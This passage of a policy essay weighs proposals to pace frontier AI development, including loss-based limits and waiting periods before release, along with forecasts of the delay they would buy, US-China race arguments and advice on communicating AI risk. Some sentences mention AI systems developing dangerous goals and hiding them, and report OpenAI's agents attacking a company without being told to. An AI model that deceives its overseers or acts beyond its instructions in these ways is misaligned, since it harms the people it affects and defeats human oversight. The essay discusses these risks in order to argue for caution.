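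Such limits require a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested combining pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, with other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic four days later. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, which companies rarely share. But he warned that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could game it. A limit on loss would also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which later teaches a model to write code and solve problems, because loss does not measure the results of that training.

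The two companies disagree about how to measure progress, though they now compare figures that each used to keep secret. Neither has agreed to a limit that would apply to it even if the other refused to accept the same limit.

#### How much time would this buy?

Lifland has forecast how these delays would affect several milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

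| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (60-day wait) |

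The pretraining delay gains so little because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. A waiting period gains more because it applies to each new AI model, so the delays add up. But researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses that his figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Counting days also leaves out some of the benefit. If Anthropic uses its six weeks to stop thieves from copying its next model, the delay could matter much more than the two or three days gained.

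#### Too weak, or a gift to China?

Many of Amodei's critics think he asks for too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) returns to his earlier comparison of the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to about 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed that figure to 85, whereas he wants the driver to stop.

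Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, which draws other companies into both the race to build it and the race to set an example. He considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor bargain. He agrees with Amodei, though, that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

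Critics also think the plan gives too few countries a say. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that a danger to everyone needs rules that apply beyond one alliance. It proposes a United Nations process to work out how to verify compliance, and would give the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks a central role in setting standards. A body with wider legitimacy would then have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would be fairer, but negotiating it could take more time than the delays in the table would provide.

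Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models, free for anyone to download and modify, that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America in both. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy is right that the plan fits badly with open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. But his numbers are evidence of how widely people use Chinese AI, not of how close China is to superintelligence.

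A better calculation supports Amodei's position. If America adopted a 60-day wait, China did not, and American superintelligence arrived 126 days later as a result, the delay would use up roughly a third to two-thirds of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The true loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would progress more slowly if those models improved more slowly. Even so, the year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the lead, so America could not take that time alone and stay ahead.

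Amodei is trying to act carefully while still wanting his own side to stay ahead. In his November essay, he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China. But as Chinese critics pointed out, the third step of his plan requires help from China, the country the plan is meant to keep behind.

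Lifland reverses the order. He would have America pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. America would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. He still prefers that America win a race, but treats racing as a fallback. This makes the offer to China more believable, but America gives up some of its lead before China has agreed to anything.

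### Changing what people hear about AI

An agreement will not last if the people who have to support it think that being first makes them safe. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky would therefore rather people did not spread the message that powerful AI is important and may come soon without also explaining how it could go wrong. He has similar doubts about vague warnings, because someone who does not know why AI is dangerous may decide too early that the danger has passed and that it is time to move as fast as possible.

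Instead, he most wants people to hear that AI could harm the people who build it, which gives listeners a reason to move slowly and work with others. He wants speakers to explain how an AI system could develop dangerous goals and hide them, in enough detail that listeners could defend a reasonable position in a long argument. He also wants people to expect developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. Repeated conversations with people one knows suit this better than a viral post.

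If a scientist tells a senator that the first country with superintelligence will have weapons nobody can match, the senator will want that country to be America. Suppose the scientist adds that nobody yet knows how to make such a system obey the country that built it, and describes how OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being told to. The senator then has reason to ask whether anyone can control the system before asking who is ahead. Karnofsky's point is easier to explain now than when he wrote his advice. He had no such example then, and he noted that AI systems did not really deceive people in the way he feared.

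Holden Karnofsky had to follow his own advice when he wrote *The Most Important Century*, a series arguing that AI could transform the world within decades. He chose a title about a century because he expected the people who worried him most to be less excited than others by such a long period. He discussed misaligned AI before how soon powerful AI might arrive, and ended with a piece against rushing into action. He also accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them, since people who came to him were more likely to listen closely. He doesn't claim to have got every trade-off right.

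Nobody has measured whether these precautions worked. The best related evidence is an experiment by Zhang and Dafoe, in which Americans who read about the risk of war became less keen on investing in military AI. But the article they read was about war between countries, while Karnofsky's advice is about AI that acts against its makers.

Explanation also has limits that better writing won't remove. Explaining how an AI might hide its goals takes much longer than repeating "Whoever wins AI, wins." And some people, including the heads of several frontier companies, understand this and race anyway. Karnofsky's advice is likely to work better on officials and voters, who haven't made up their minds, than on founders with a company to run.

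### Three checks on one's own reasoning

Before acting on the preference, people who still want their own side to be first can ask whether they would accept the same argument from a rival, what evidence would change their view of who is trustworthy, and whether their plan still works if their side's leadership changes. Amodei's statement that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" is a good argument to test with these questions, because he is plainly worried about haste but gives this as a reason not to pause.

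**Would I accept it from a rival?** A Chinese official could argue that China must not pause, because it must not allow a country that openly seeks lasting superiority to build AI first. Amodei would presumably not accept this, since he wants China to help slow AI down. He could reply that the cases differ because Americans can vote out their government and take it to court. An official from a third country, such as Brazil or Indonesia, could assess that reply and might well prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. But she need not agree that America should refuse to pause, because if both countries paused and could verify it, neither would be first. The argument is therefore a fair objection to America pausing alone, but a poor one to both countries pausing together.

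**What evidence would change my mind?** The statement sorts countries by their type of government, so it is hard to see what a Chinese company or regulator could do to earn more trust. It is also vague about the danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what it means for China to lead in AI, including in which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. Without answers, nobody can tell when the danger has grown or shrunk. Amodei comes closer to passing this check on safety. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not name the evidence that would convince him.

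Someone who shares his view could write down in advance what evidence would change their trust in each developer. Trust in China might rise if it let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres for two years and they found no hidden project. Trust in America might fall if its government used AI to get around a court ruling, and trust in a company might fall if its embedded evaluators reported that it had concealed an incident. It also helps to write down how much each event should matter, because in the earlier calculation about racing, raising the value of a rival's safe victory from 0.3 to 0.7 was enough to reverse the decision.

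**Does it still work under new leaders?** The wording passes this check, because "authoritarian states" would include America if America became one. The policies that go with it do less well. Export controls and a large American lead would give more power to whoever governs the United States next, whether or not Amodei trusts them. The White House accord depends on one president and six executives keeping their word, and a later head of Anthropic could drop the 14-day wait, which the company adopted as an experiment. The laws Amodei proposes would last better, because a new government would have to repeal them in public. A person can make this check harder by imagining the plausible successor he trusts least.

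A more modest aim would pass the checks more easily. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks only that democracies keep enough technological, economic and military strength to deter aggression and defend themselves. Only one country can be first, but both can be strong enough to defend themselves, so Americans could accept the same argument from China.
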